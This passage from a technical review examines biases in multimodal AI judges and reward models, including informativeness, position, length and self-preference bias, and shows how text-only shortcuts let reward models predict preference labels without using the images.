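When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question first and use its own answer as a reference for judging, its overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points, although this method might be expected to help judges that can get the facts right but fail to check them. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where people preferred the less informative answer, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where they preferred the more informative one. A short reference makes a judge more likely to reject an answer for including true details that the reference lacks. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash identified a car as a Volkswagen by its badge, then rejected an answer that also inferred from a charging cable that the car was electric or hybrid.

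Their method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the two answers themselves:

1. The judge revises each answer with the image in view. It corrects errors, removes unsupported claims and notes why, and leaves true details in place. In one case "Boeing 747" became "a commercial airliner", because the picture didn't reveal the model.
2. It merges the revised answers into a single text, the anchor, which should contain the corrected version of every detail in either answer.
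3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The first two steps need only one call to the model. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the whole procedure took 7.47 seconds per pair, compared with 3.87 for ordinary judging.

BIRCH raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge from 66.5% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and from 85.3% to 90.1% where they preferred the more informative one. GPT-4o still picked the more informative answer in about 79% of pairs, only slightly less often than before, so most of the improvement came from picking it in the right pairs. Across the eight judges and two benchmarks, gains calculated from the printed accuracies ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points and were largest for the stronger models.

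An informativeness bias of 44.8 points remained, and 45.3% is still worse than guessing. One reason is that the judge can copy an error from an answer into the anchor. For a chart that showed 5,200 million likes, GPT-4o copied the figure of 5.2 million from the longer answer into its anchor, then judged that answer to match it. Still, anchors are usually better than the answers they come from. GPT-5 gave the original answers average correctness scores of 3.10 and 3.21, compared with 4.38 for Gemini-2.5-Flash's anchors and 3.74 for those of the much weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B.

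### From benchmark verdicts to training labels

Zou and colleagues studied verdicts on benchmarks, not training labels, so the effect on training data is an inference. For a rough estimate of how large it could be, suppose GPT-4o labelled pairs like those in MLLM-as-a-Judge and picked the more informative answer in 82% of them. Suppose also that a text-only model could identify that answer 91% of the time, which is how often the human raters agreed with GPT-4o. By the formula used earlier for recognising an answer's author, the text-only model would predict about 76% of the labels, assuming it identifies the more informative answer equally well whichever answer GPT-4o picks.

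The figure may be too high for VLFeedback, where GPT-4V rated faithfulness separately, which could have made it check the image more carefully. The chosen answer is the longer one in only 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, a lower share than we would expect if GPT-4V strongly preferred fuller answers. Settling the question would require collecting blind informativeness ratings for a sample of VLFeedback pairs and comparing them with the labels.

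### The order, length and authorship of answers

Other biases in judge models create text-only shortcuts only if the text reveals which answer the bias favours. Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, usually doesn't meet this condition. If the order is random, position bias makes the labels noisier without linking them to any wording. But if one model's answers always come first, the bias favours one of the models, and that model's style then helps to predict the label.

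The size of position bias varies greatly. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) translated VL-RewardBench and a set of chart questions into 24 languages and showed judges each pair in both orders. On the translated VL-RewardBench, accuracy differed between the two orders by an average of 2.49 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 55.90 points for InternVL-3.5-2B. The difference was also larger outside English. It averaged 15.79 points in English and 31.18 in the other languages for the InternVL-3.5 family, and 5.11 and 9.95 for the Gemma-3 family. Laskar and colleagues averaged accuracy over both orders to limit the effect, and anyone labelling training data could do the same.

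Length bias, by contrast, is visible in the text. Laskar and colleagues measured how often judges preferred a longer but incorrect answer. Averaged over all 25 languages, the rates for open models ranged from 34.1% to 43.0% on VL-RewardBench and from 50.3% to 70.8% on the chart questions. A judge that guessed would also pick some long wrong answers, so a rate above zero doesn't by itself show length bias.

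The chart data had no human labels, so GPT-5 labeled it. In a check of 300 samples, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time. That is good agreement, but accuracy on this set still measures agreement with GPT-5, so a reward model can score higher by sharing GPT-5's biases.

A judge may also favour its own answers, though high marks for them may simply reflect their quality. To separate bias from quality, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and then score one another's captions and their own, which produced about 1.3 million scores. They averaged the scores for each combination of writer and judge, then rescaled the averages first by judge, to make strict and lenient judges comparable, and then by writer, so that a model with generally good captions gained no advantage.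 A positive result for a model judging itself means that it rated its own captions higher than the other models did, after allowing for how generously each one marks.

All 12 models had positive scores, whether or not the judges also received human-written reference captions. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and the maximum possible with 12 judges is about 3.3. Because of the rescaling, these scores measure how far a model's rating of its own work stands out from the other judges' ratings, not how many marks it adds. References didn't consistently lower the scores. Removing them raised GPT-4o's score from 0.55 to 1.08 but lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 2.64 to 1.84.

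Koyama and colleagues also found favouritism among related models. Four models built on Qwen language models tended to favour one another, with positive scores in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a different model. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reused parts of its training data or pipeline. Choosing a judge that wrote none of the answers therefore doesn't rule out favouritism.

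Familiar phrasing is one possible cause, and it would be detectable in the text. Another is that a model may misread an image when writing and then misread it the same way when judging. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro captioned some pieces of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It later gave this caption full marks, whereas most other judges scored it below their usual average. A text-only model could exploit such repeated misreadings only if they followed a pattern.

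Averaging several judges reduced the favouritism. Without references, GPT-4o's captions got a preference score of 1.08 when GPT-4o judged them itself and 0.23 when a weighted combination of five models did. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o on one benchmark (rank correlation of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590 against 0.615). Koyama and colleagues tested only one-sentence captions, so the results may not carry over to longer answers.

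### Grading when part of the input is missing or wrong

Single-answer grading, the method used for VLFeedback, also has weaknesses. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked 26 models to grade an answer from 1 to 10, then grade it again after a change to the question or the image. The grade should fall if the change removes or contradicts the evidence for the answer, and stay the same if the change doesn't affect the answer's quality. The benchmark has 1,804 samples from 29 sources.

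For changes that should lower the grade, Lee and colleagues divide the drop by the largest drop possible. If y is the first grade and ŷ the second, the result is

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

An answer that falls from 9 to 7 gets 2/8, or 0.25. A judge's score is the average over all answers whose first grade was above 1. For changes that should make no difference, the score is 1 minus the ratio of the grade change to the largest possible change. A score of 1 is ideal in both cases. The table gives the averages over all the judges.

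| Change | What the grade should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A black image replaces the picture | Fall | 0.287 |
| The question disappears | Fall | 0.317 |
| Both the picture and the question disappear | Fall | 0.547 |
| An unrelated question replaces the original | Fall | 0.976 |
| An unrelated picture replaces the original | Fall | 0.516 |
| The question gains a detailed caption of the picture | Stay the same | 0.856 |
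| A text-only task gains an unrelated picture | Stay the same | 0.905 |
| The picture changes in ways that preserve its content | Stay the same | 0.835 |
| Words from the question appear on the picture | Stay the same | 0.874 |

The judges nearly always noticed an unrelated question, which they could detect by comparing two pieces of text. They were much less reliable at noticing an unrelated picture. If a judge grades an answer almost as highly with the wrong picture as with the right one, the grade must come largely from the text, and a text-only model has a good chance of predicting it.

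Individual models varied widely around these averages. With a black image, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.912 and Claude-Opus-4.5, with extended reasoning, scored 0.680, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.192 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.049. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained specifically to judge, scored 0.147. Evidently, neither strong general ability nor training as a judge guarantees that a model will flag a missing picture.

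Lee and colleagues gave three judges the option to abstain, because an answer without its picture may be impossible to grade. The judges abstained on 6.5% to 26.1% of the samples. On the remaining samples, their average score for missing pictures and questions was even lower than before, probably because they had abstained in many cases where they noticed the problem. Prompts that made the judges inspect the question, picture and answer in turn helped a little, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645.

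### How people choose

Human annotators look at the picture, but they also respond to style. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap et al., 2024) analysed 30,000 conversations from a public website where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *WildVision* (2024) describes a similar site that reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names stops users from voting based on a model's reputation, but they still see each answer's length and formatting.

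Chou and colleagues estimated the effect of style by extending the Bradley-Terry model. The standard version predicts a vote from the general strength of the two models. They added the differences in length, formatting and number of named entities between the two answers:

P(first answer wins) = σ( difference in model strength + γ · difference in style )

The coefficient γ measures how strongly a style feature is associated with winning. For length it was 0.27 overall, so between two equally strong models, a difference of one unit in Chou and colleagues' normalised length difference would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The length coefficient was 0.46 for requests to describe an image, which gives about 61%, and 0.19 for homework questions. The coefficient for the number of named entities was 0.13, and most formatting features had little effect.

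These coefficients don't prove that voters are biased towards length, because the fitted model controls for each system's overall quality but not for the quality of each answer. A longer description may deserve to win because it covers more of the picture. Whatever the reason, if longer descriptions win more often, a text-only model can use length to predict the label. Length will predict the label best for captions, where a longer answer also has more room for unsupported details.

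People also disagree with one another. In 100 of these comparisons, users and expert annotators chose the same answer 72% of the time, excluding ties, and the experts agreed among themselves 77% of the time. Random disagreement only adds noise to the labels, but a reward model can learn from the text a preference that most voters share, such as one for longer captions.

The MM-RLHF procedure gives annotators more reason to check the image than a quick vote does. Zhang and colleagues had them score each answer separately for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, explain their scores, and then rank the answers. Experts periodically reviewed the work and sent poor annotations back. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. The overall ranking still combines faithfulness with helpfulness, so a detailed answer with a small error can rank above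 a plain, correct one. Researchers could use the separate faithfulness scores to count how often that happened.

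## How much of the preference label text alone predicts

Editing traces and annotators' tastes matter only if a model can learn them from the wording. To measure how much it can learn this way, Li and colleagues trained the same reward model on the same pairs with and without the images. On all three of their datasets, the version without images predicted almost as many held-out labels correctly as the version with them.

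### Training and testing without the images

Li and colleagues used VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They set aside 1,000 VLFeedback instructions and 400 pairs from each of the other two datasets for testing. That left 79,258 VLFeedback instructions, 16,336 POVID pairs and 5,265 RLHF-V pairs for training. No image appears in both the training and test parts of a dataset, so a model can't do well on the test by remembering images from training.

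Every reward model started from InternVL2-8B, with a scoring layer in place of the layer that produces words. Training changed the language model, the scoring layer and the small module that passes the vision encoder's output to the language model. The vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, stayed fixed. Each model went through its training data once. For every dataset, Li and colleagues also trained a text-only model from the same starting weights on the same pairs, but without the images. They tested all the models with and without images. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer got the higher score.

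| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The text-only model got 398 of POVID's 400 pairs right. On RLHF-V it got 342 right, six fewer than the model with images, which is too small a difference to show that the images helped. The VLFeedback test contains several pairs per instruction, so the 1.7-point difference there is more likely to reflect a real but small benefit from images.

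The bottom row shows how much the models trained with images depended on them. Without the images, accuracy fell by 4.6 points on VLFeedback, 2.7 on RLHF-V and 1.2 on POVID. Part of this drop may only reflect the unfamiliar input, since these models had never scored an answer without an image. The text-only model for VLFeedback got 85.4% right without images, so most of the labels that the other model got right only with images could be predicted from the text.

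Guessing already gives 50%, which makes a raw comparison of accuracies somewhat misleading. A formula in *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting chance accuracy from both figures before dividing one by the other:

share kept without the image = (text-only accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

By this measure, the models trained and tested without images kept 95% of the above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback, 99% on POVID and 96% on RLHF-V. The models trained with images but tested without them kept 88%, 98% and 93%.

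The table shows that these datasets don't require a model to use the images, but not that 95% of what a VLFeedback model learns is a shortcut. Some text evidence is sound, such as a garbled sentence or a reply to a different question. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *BaseReward* that preference data without images can make a reward model better at judging answers about images. A model may also use the image and reach the same verdict the text would have suggested. Whether the text rules are shortcuts depends on how well they work on pairs made in another way.

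### Testing each model on the other datasets

Li and colleagues therefore tested each model on the other two datasets as well. These are the results for the standard models, which had images in both training and testing:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Average on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
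| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 71.3 |

Accuracy averages 91.4% across the three same-dataset tests and 68.1% across the six cross-dataset tests, a gap of 23.2 points before rounding. The text-only models, too, did well on held-out pairs from their own dataset and poorly on pairs from the others, which suggests that much of what they had learned was a shortcut rather than sound evidence.

Some test sets are easier than others (the VLFeedback model did better on POVID than on its own held-out pairs), but this can't explain the gap, because each column of the table compares three models on identical pairs. On RLHF-V's 400 test pairs, the model trained on RLHF-V got 87.0% right, the one trained on VLFeedback 69.0% and the one trained on POVID 47.8%. In every column, the model trained on that dataset beats each of the other two, by 10.5 to 39.2 points, and these margins also average 23.2.

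A more serious objection is that "preferred" may mean different things in different datasets. Li and colleagues assume, without testing this, that faithful and helpful answers are preferred in all three. VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness and ethics as well as faithfulness, whereas in POVID the rejected answer differs from the chosen one mainly in its false details. A model can't learn from POVID which of two true answers is more useful. A model trained on POVID could check every answer against its image perfectly and still do badly on many VLFeedback pairs, so the POVID model's 60.0% on VLFeedback is weak evidence of a shortcut. The objection is weaker for the model trained on VLFeedback and tested on POVID, because VLFeedback's ratings include faithfulness and that model got 89.5% of the POVID pairs right.

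It is also weak between POVID and RLHF-V, because in both datasets the rejected answer is the one with additional false statements. A model that had learned from POVID to check answers against the image should score clearly above 50% on RLHF-V. It scored 47.8%, which is the hardest of the six figures to explain without a text-only shortcut.

The POVID model may still have learned something about images despite scoring 47.8%. The chosen answer is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V. A model that always picked the shorter answer would get at most 32.2% of RLHF-V's pairs right, if the test pairs resemble the training pairs in this respect. A score near 50% could therefore come from a preference for shorter answers combined with some checking of answers against the image. RLHF-V's errors may also be harder for a vision-language model to detect, because they are mistakes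 that such a model made, whereas GPT-4V invented POVID's errors on request.

Li and colleagues don't report what share of these labels a person, or an ideal model, would get right by checking the images carefully. It is probably below 100%, since preference labels contain errors and close calls. Expert annotators agreed with one another only 77% of the time on the comparisons from a public website that Chou and colleagues studied.

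Text rules can exceed that ceiling because they can predict labels that the image doesn't support, such as the label on any POVID pair whose "correct" answer also contains a hallucination. So a model that relied on the images might never reach the same-dataset average of 91.4%, and part of the 23.2-point gap may be accuracy that a good reward model wouldn't have.

A good part of the gap also appears avoidable. Li and colleagues' reweighting method raised the cross-dataset average to 78.5% using the same training pairs, so at least 10.4 of the 23.2 points were not due to conflicting standards or a limit on achievable accuracy.

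### Length and the amount of training data

The text-only models learned more than how to compare answer lengths. Their same-dataset accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the chosen answer was longer in half of the pairs.

For POVID, this result was inevitable because the text-only model made only two mistakes on the full set of 400 pairs. The chosen answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, and if the test pairs follow the same pattern, balancing keeps about 252 of them. Even if both mistakes were among those, accuracy would be 99.2%. The balanced test is more informative for RLHF-V, where the text-only model made 58 mistakes. Balancing keeps about 258 of its pairs, so in the worst case, with all 58 mistakes among them, accuracy would drop to 77.5%, which is still far above guessing.

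The control provides little evidence about cues other than length, such as stock phrases or the number of objects an answer mentions, because these can vary independently of which answer is longer.

VLFeedback is much larger than the other two datasets, which suggests another simple explanation: the POVID and RLHF-V models might transfer badly because they had too little data. Li and colleagues tested this by training on random samples of VLFeedback:

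| VLFeedback instructions | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Average on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 67.3 | 78.8 |
| 5,000 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| 79,000 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

Training on about 26 times as much data improved cross-dataset accuracy by half a point. However, the VLFeedback samples match the smaller datasets only in the number of instructions. VLFeedback has four answers to each instruction, which leaves almost five pairs per instruction in the full dataset after ties are removed, so 3,000 instructions provide roughly 14,500 pairs. That is slightly fewer than in POVID, so a shortage of pairs can't be why the POVID model averaged only 53.9% on the other datasets. It is nearly three times as many as in RLHF-V, which makes the control less conclusive for that dataset. Still, the nearly flat results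 for VLFeedback make it doubtful that more pairs of the same kind would help RLHF-V much.

Li and colleagues believe that the datasets transfer differently mainly because their text-only shortcuts differ in strength. The size experiment doesn't test this, and the other results support it only partly. POVID, whose labels the text predicts almost perfectly, does transfer worst. But text-only accuracy is nearly the same on VLFeedback (85.4%) and RLHF-V (85.5%), while the VLFeedback model got 89.5% of POVID's pairs right and the RLHF-V model only 75.0%. Each VLFeedback pair contains answers from two different models, whereas in RLHF-V the chosen answer is a corrected version of the rejected one. VLFeedback's answers therefore differ in more varied ways, which may matter as much for transfer as how well the text predicts the labels.

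### Pairs that defeat the text-only model

A fall in accuracy from one dataset to another doesn't by itself show that text is to blame. To connect the two, Li and colleagues looked at which pairs the model with images got wrong. They took the text-only model trained on the same data and ran it on another dataset's test set, then split the set into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues had divided the SNLI test set in the same way with their classifier that saw only the hypotheses. Shortcut-failure degradation (SFD) is the difference in the standard model's accuracy between the two parts:

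SFD = accuracy with images where the text-only model is right − accuracy with images where the text-only model is wrong

An invented test set of 100 pairs shows how the calculation works:

| | Text-only model right | Text-only model wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Pairs that the model with images gets right | 51 | 18 | 69 |
| Accuracy of the model with images | 85% | 45% | 69% |

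The SFD is 85 − 45 = 40 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the model with images would score about 69% on both parts, and the SFD would be close to zero. If the model with images always gave the same verdict as the text-only model, the SFD would be 100 points.

Over the six cross-dataset tests, the SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5. Li and colleagues also found that the two kinds of model gave correlated scores in two of these tests. They conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the scoring even when a model has the images.

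However, pairs that defeat a text-only model may be harder for any model, and this alone would produce a positive SFD. For example, a test set might have 36 easy pairs that both models get right and 64 hard pairs on which both guess independently. Each model then gets about 68 pairs right, which is close to the real cross-dataset average. Of the 68 pairs that the text-only model gets right, the model with images gets 52 right (the 36 easy pairs and half of the 32 hard ones), or 76.5%. On the 32 pairs that the text-only model gets wrong, it scores 50%. The SFD is therefore 26.5 points, even though the models have no rule in common.

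At that accuracy, 26.5 points is the most that difficulty can account for, provided that neither model does worse than guessing on any pair and their mistakes are otherwise independent. If m is the accuracy of the model with images, the general limit is

largest SFD from difficulty alone = 1 − 1/(2m)

which comes to 50 points for a perfect model and less for all others. Difficulty could thus explain the lowest SFD of 14.2 points and a good part of the average. It can't explain all of the 39.5 points, and the highest value, 57.5, exceeds the limit for any accuracy.

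The rest must come from pairs on which the two models tend to fail together. One possible cause is a shared text-only shortcut that favors the wrong answer. Another is wrong labels, since two models that judge the answers correctly will then both count as mistaken. The same happens if the test set's annotators wanted something that the training set's annotators didn't. Both models also started from InternVL2-8B and may have kept some of its biases.

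One way to separate these causes would be to split the same test set using a text-only model trained on a different dataset. Wrong labels and biases from InternVL2-8B would still make the standard model's mistakes overlap with those of this text-only model. A shortcut learned from one training set should produce a clearly larger SFD when the text-only model is trained on that same set. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the SFD supports their conclusion but doesn't measure how much of the shared failure is due to text.

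### Transfer in later datasets

*DT2IT-MRM*, a later paper by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, reports more cross-dataset tests. They trained reward models separately on several public datasets and on samples of their own preference pairs, in which a single model writes both answers to most questions. They then tested the models on three benchmarks, one of which, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, comes from the same project as the MM-RLHF dataset. The table gives accuracies in per cent. It also includes RLAIF-V, whose labels come from open vision-language models, and MMPR v1.2, another public collection of preference pairs.

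| Training data | Pairs | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 94.7 | 51.2 | 75.7 |
| DT2IT-MRM's own pairs | 50,000 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 71.9 |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 81.8 | 63.4 | 74.9 |
| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 73.5 | 70.9 | 64.4 |
| DT2IT-MRM's own pairs | 337,000 | 81.2 | 77.7 | 78.8 |

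The model trained on MM-RLHF scored 94.7% on the MM-RLHF project's own benchmark but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, no better than guessing. VL-RewardBench is designed to be hard, but a model trained on the same number of pairs from DT2IT-MRM scored 75.9% on it. The MM-RLHF project's own reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score, showed a similar gap, with 82% on the project's benchmark and 50.2% on VL-RewardBench.

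On Multimodal RewardBench, however, the model trained on MM-RLHF scored 75.7%, higher than the models trained on any other public dataset in the table, so it had learned something that transfers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that it relied on the style of the four models that wrote most of MM-RLHF's answers, which would fit its failure on VL-RewardBench. But they didn't train a text-only model on MM-RLHF, so the link to wording is a conjecture.

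Other causes are possible, such as a benchmark that covers subjects missing from the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on about 200,000 pairs from sources including MM-RLHF, VLFeedback and RLHF-V. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 84.3% on visual question answering and 42.9% on safety and bias. They expect that suitable training data would improve the safety and bias score.

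Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also added five unfiltered public datasets, including MM-RLHF, to their initial 470,000 pairs, doubling the training set. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.9% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but fell from 79.1% to 77.9% on VL-RewardBench and from 79.3% to 74.2% on Multimodal RewardBench. Because the three benchmarks differ greatly in size, whether overall accuracy rose or fell depends on how it is averaged. The plain mean of the three accuracies rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, while accuracy over all 6,128 samples fell from 79.4% to 75.5%.

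They attribute the losses to noise in the public data. Noise alone should have lowered all three scores, so the added data probably also contained some pattern that MM-RLHF-RewardBench shares. Their later runs, which used filtered public data, suggest that the pattern came from MM-RLHF. Accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench was 82.4% with RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback in the mix, and rose to 89.4% after they added MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle, a dataset of user votes. That rise amounts to 12 more correct verdicts, because the benchmark has just 170 samples. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points on VL-RewardBench and hardly moved on Multimodal RewardBench. The pattern could be a writing style, but it could equally be a standard that MM-RLHF's annotators applied to both the training data and the benchmark.

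Two small experiments show why the text should be tested separately. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained only a scoring layer on top of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, leaving the model's weights unchanged. In one experiment, the chosen answers were captions written by people and the rejected ones were captions written by a model for the same images, so authorship alone predicted every label. The resulting scorer got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, evidently because the features that marked human captions pointed to the wrong answer in most of the benchmark's pairs.

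In the other experiment, the rejected answer was the caption of a different image. The scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. The text alone shouldn't predict the label here, because the chosen and rejected captions come from the same pool. The scorer has to use the image, but only to match the topic, for instance to detect that a caption about horses doesn't belong to a photograph of a kitchen. This doesn't help when both answers describe the same photograph, and Li, Fan and colleagues report that the scorer relied on length and style instead. A model can therefore fail on a new benchmark even if text couldn't predict its training labels, so the poor transfer from MM-RLHF to VL-RewardBench can't replace a text-only test of MM-RLHF.

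## Why training with images does not prevent the shortcut

Li and colleagues gave their standard reward models an image with every training pair, yet these models lost little accuracy when tested without images on data from the same dataset. Part of the reason is that the training loss falls as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens, regardless of the cause. A model that already separates a pair by its wording therefore gains little from also checking the image. But this explains the result only if models learn to use the wording before they learn to check the image, and the evidence for that is less direct.

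### How the training signal shrinks

The loss on a pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(v, q, a⁺) − r(v, q, a⁻) is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.27 when the chosen answer leads by one point, 0.05 at three points and less than 0.01 at five.

Now suppose that the gap is the sum of a part that depends only on the text and a part that depends on the image. For a weight w that affects only the image part, the gradient has the size

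(1 − σ(Δ_text + Δ_image)) · |∂Δ_image / ∂w|

In the sofa example, the first factor starts at 0.5, both for the weights that could check the photograph for a tennis ball and for those that could penalise "next to" phrases. If the phrase rule alone brings the gap to three points, the factor drops to about a tenth of its starting value, and the gradient for the weights that could look for the ball shrinks in proportion. Likewise, if the model first learned to look for the ball, the gradient for learning the phrase rule would be small.

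However, the factor is large on pairs that the text rule gets wrong. If the rule puts the wrong answer ahead by three points, the factor is 0.95, twenty times as large as on a pair that the rule gets right by the same margin. If the rule gets 85 of 100 pairs right and 15 wrong, always by three points, the 15 exceptions supply 78% of the total push on the score gaps. In a dataset like RLHF-V, where the text-only model got about 85% of the held-out labels right, the exceptions should therefore keep pushing the model to find something better than its text rule.

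Exceptions push the model towards the image only if the image explains why they are exceptions. A wrongly labelled pair doesn't help, and a model with billions of weights may fit the remaining exceptions with a more complicated text rule. The text-only model predicted POVID's labels almost perfectly, so that dataset has hardly any exceptions to learn from. The gradient argument is strongest there, which fits POVID's poor transfer to the other datasets. Li and colleagues don't report how the score gaps developed during training, so the three-point gaps here are only illustrations.

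*UniMod* (2026) did track such losses, in classifiers that diagnose disease from a medical image and accompanying text. On glaucoma data, a model trained on text alone reached an AUC of 0.814, and one trained on images alone reached 0.734. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above one without it. In joint training, the loss of the combined prediction fell to 0.026, while the loss of the image branch stayed at 0.774. Assigning a probability of one half to each outcome of a yes-or-no diagnosis would give a loss of 0.69, so the image branch had learned very little about diagnosis by itself. The combined model still used the image, though, since its performance fell sharply when either input was missing.

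### What happens when the text offers an easier route

*Same Reward, Different Skills* comes closer to a direct test, although it concerns reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, not reward-model training. Its main experiment trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on plots of labelled points. A typical question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point without naming that point. The same question appeared with different plots and different answers, so the text alone could not determine the answer. Training raised accuracy on new, denser plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a shorter control run, blank grey images produced essentially none of the improvement that real images produced after the same amount of training.

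The experimenters then added a caption that answered the training question. The images, the reward and the amount of training stayed the same, but the improvement shrank by nearly two thirds. This is good evidence that a shortcut in the text can keep a model from learning to use the images it receives. The shortcut in preference pairs is less complete, because the wording hints at the label without stating it.

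Another result from the plots conflicts with a simple version of the gradient argument. The training reward had passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, yet accuracy on the denser plots kept rising until step 75. A model can evidently still learn a lot from a small remaining signal if that signal depends on the image. So a low loss on preference pairs doesn't by itself prove that a reward model has stopped learning from images, because that also depends on what the remaining errors have in common.

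Shortcuts can also rely on images rather than text. *ASTERISM* (2026) examines questions about several images, where a model may find the answer in just one of them. The usual reward checks only the final answer, so a correct answer based on one image gets the same reward as one that combines evidence from all of them. The reward therefore does not discourage a model that already takes the shortcut from continuing to do so.

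### Why the model may learn the wording first

Unimodal bias is the tendency of a network with several inputs to rely on one of them. Mathematical work on this bias offers a reason why a network can learn to use one input before another. It studies deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Each input passes through its own layers until a later layer merges them. These networks are simple enough that researchers can calculate how long the unimodal phase lasts, which is the time during which the network has learned to use one input but not yet the other.

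A very small network shows how the phase arises. Its inputs are one number for the text and one for the image, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The network multiplies each number by two weights in succession and adds the results. Training starts from tiny weights and reduces the squared error. Let a be the text's correlation with the target, b the image's correlation with the target, and c the correlation between text and image, with a > b > ac.

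1. While all the weights are tiny, each pathway grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its input's correlation with the target. The text pathway grows faster because a is greater than b.
2. At time T_text, the text pathway has grown large enough to predict whatever the text can predict. The image pathway is still tiny.
3. From then on, the image pathway grows at the slower rate b − ac, because only the part of the target that the text hasn't explained still drives learning.

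The image pathway becomes useful at time T_image, and for very small starting weights the ratio of the two times is

T_image / T_text = 1 + (a − b) / (b − ac)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the image pathway takes 1.6 times as long as the text pathway if text and image are uncorrelated, four times as long if their correlation is 0.5, and 16 times as long if it is 0.6. The delay grows as the image adds less to what the text already predicts. Preference data with a strong text-only shortcut resemble the long-delay case.

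In deeper networks, the unimodal phase also lasts longer when the inputs merge at a later layer. The phase can become permanent if the network has more weights than it needs to fit the training data. Such a network may fit every training example, including the noise, using only one input, which leaves no error from which to learn the other.

These results extend to nonlinear networks in certain settings, but a reward model built on InternVL2-8B differs in important ways. It starts from pretrained weights that aren't tiny, it can already relate words to images to some extent, and its loss is not the squared error. The theory therefore suggests that a reward model will tend to neglect the image at first, but it doesn't predict for how long.

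If there is such a delay, training might end before the delay does. Li and colleagues made a single pass through the data, which took about 64 updates of 256 pairs each for POVID and 41 updates of 128 pairs each for RLHF-V. However, using far more VLFeedback data hardly improved transfer, which suggests that stopping early isn't the main problem for that dataset. Testing checkpoints with and without images throughout training would show whether the models learn to use the text first.

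Text could gain a further advantage from the order of training, because developers usually build vision-language models around a language model that has already learned from text alone. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that adding vision afterwards yields representations that miss synergistic information, which only the combination of inputs provides. For example, whether "next to a tennis ball" is true of a photograph depends on both the phrase and the image. But the paper's experiments used stereo and multiview images, so applying its argument to text is an extrapolation. The improvement on the coordinate plots also shows that a vision-language model can still learn to combine images and text when the reward depends on it.

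### Image detail and the frozen encoder

Li and colleagues attribute the preference for text to an imbalance of information. An image contains many shapes, textures and background details, while an answer names only a few things. They argue that a model with limited capacity learns the easiest features first, and in preference data these are regularities in the text.

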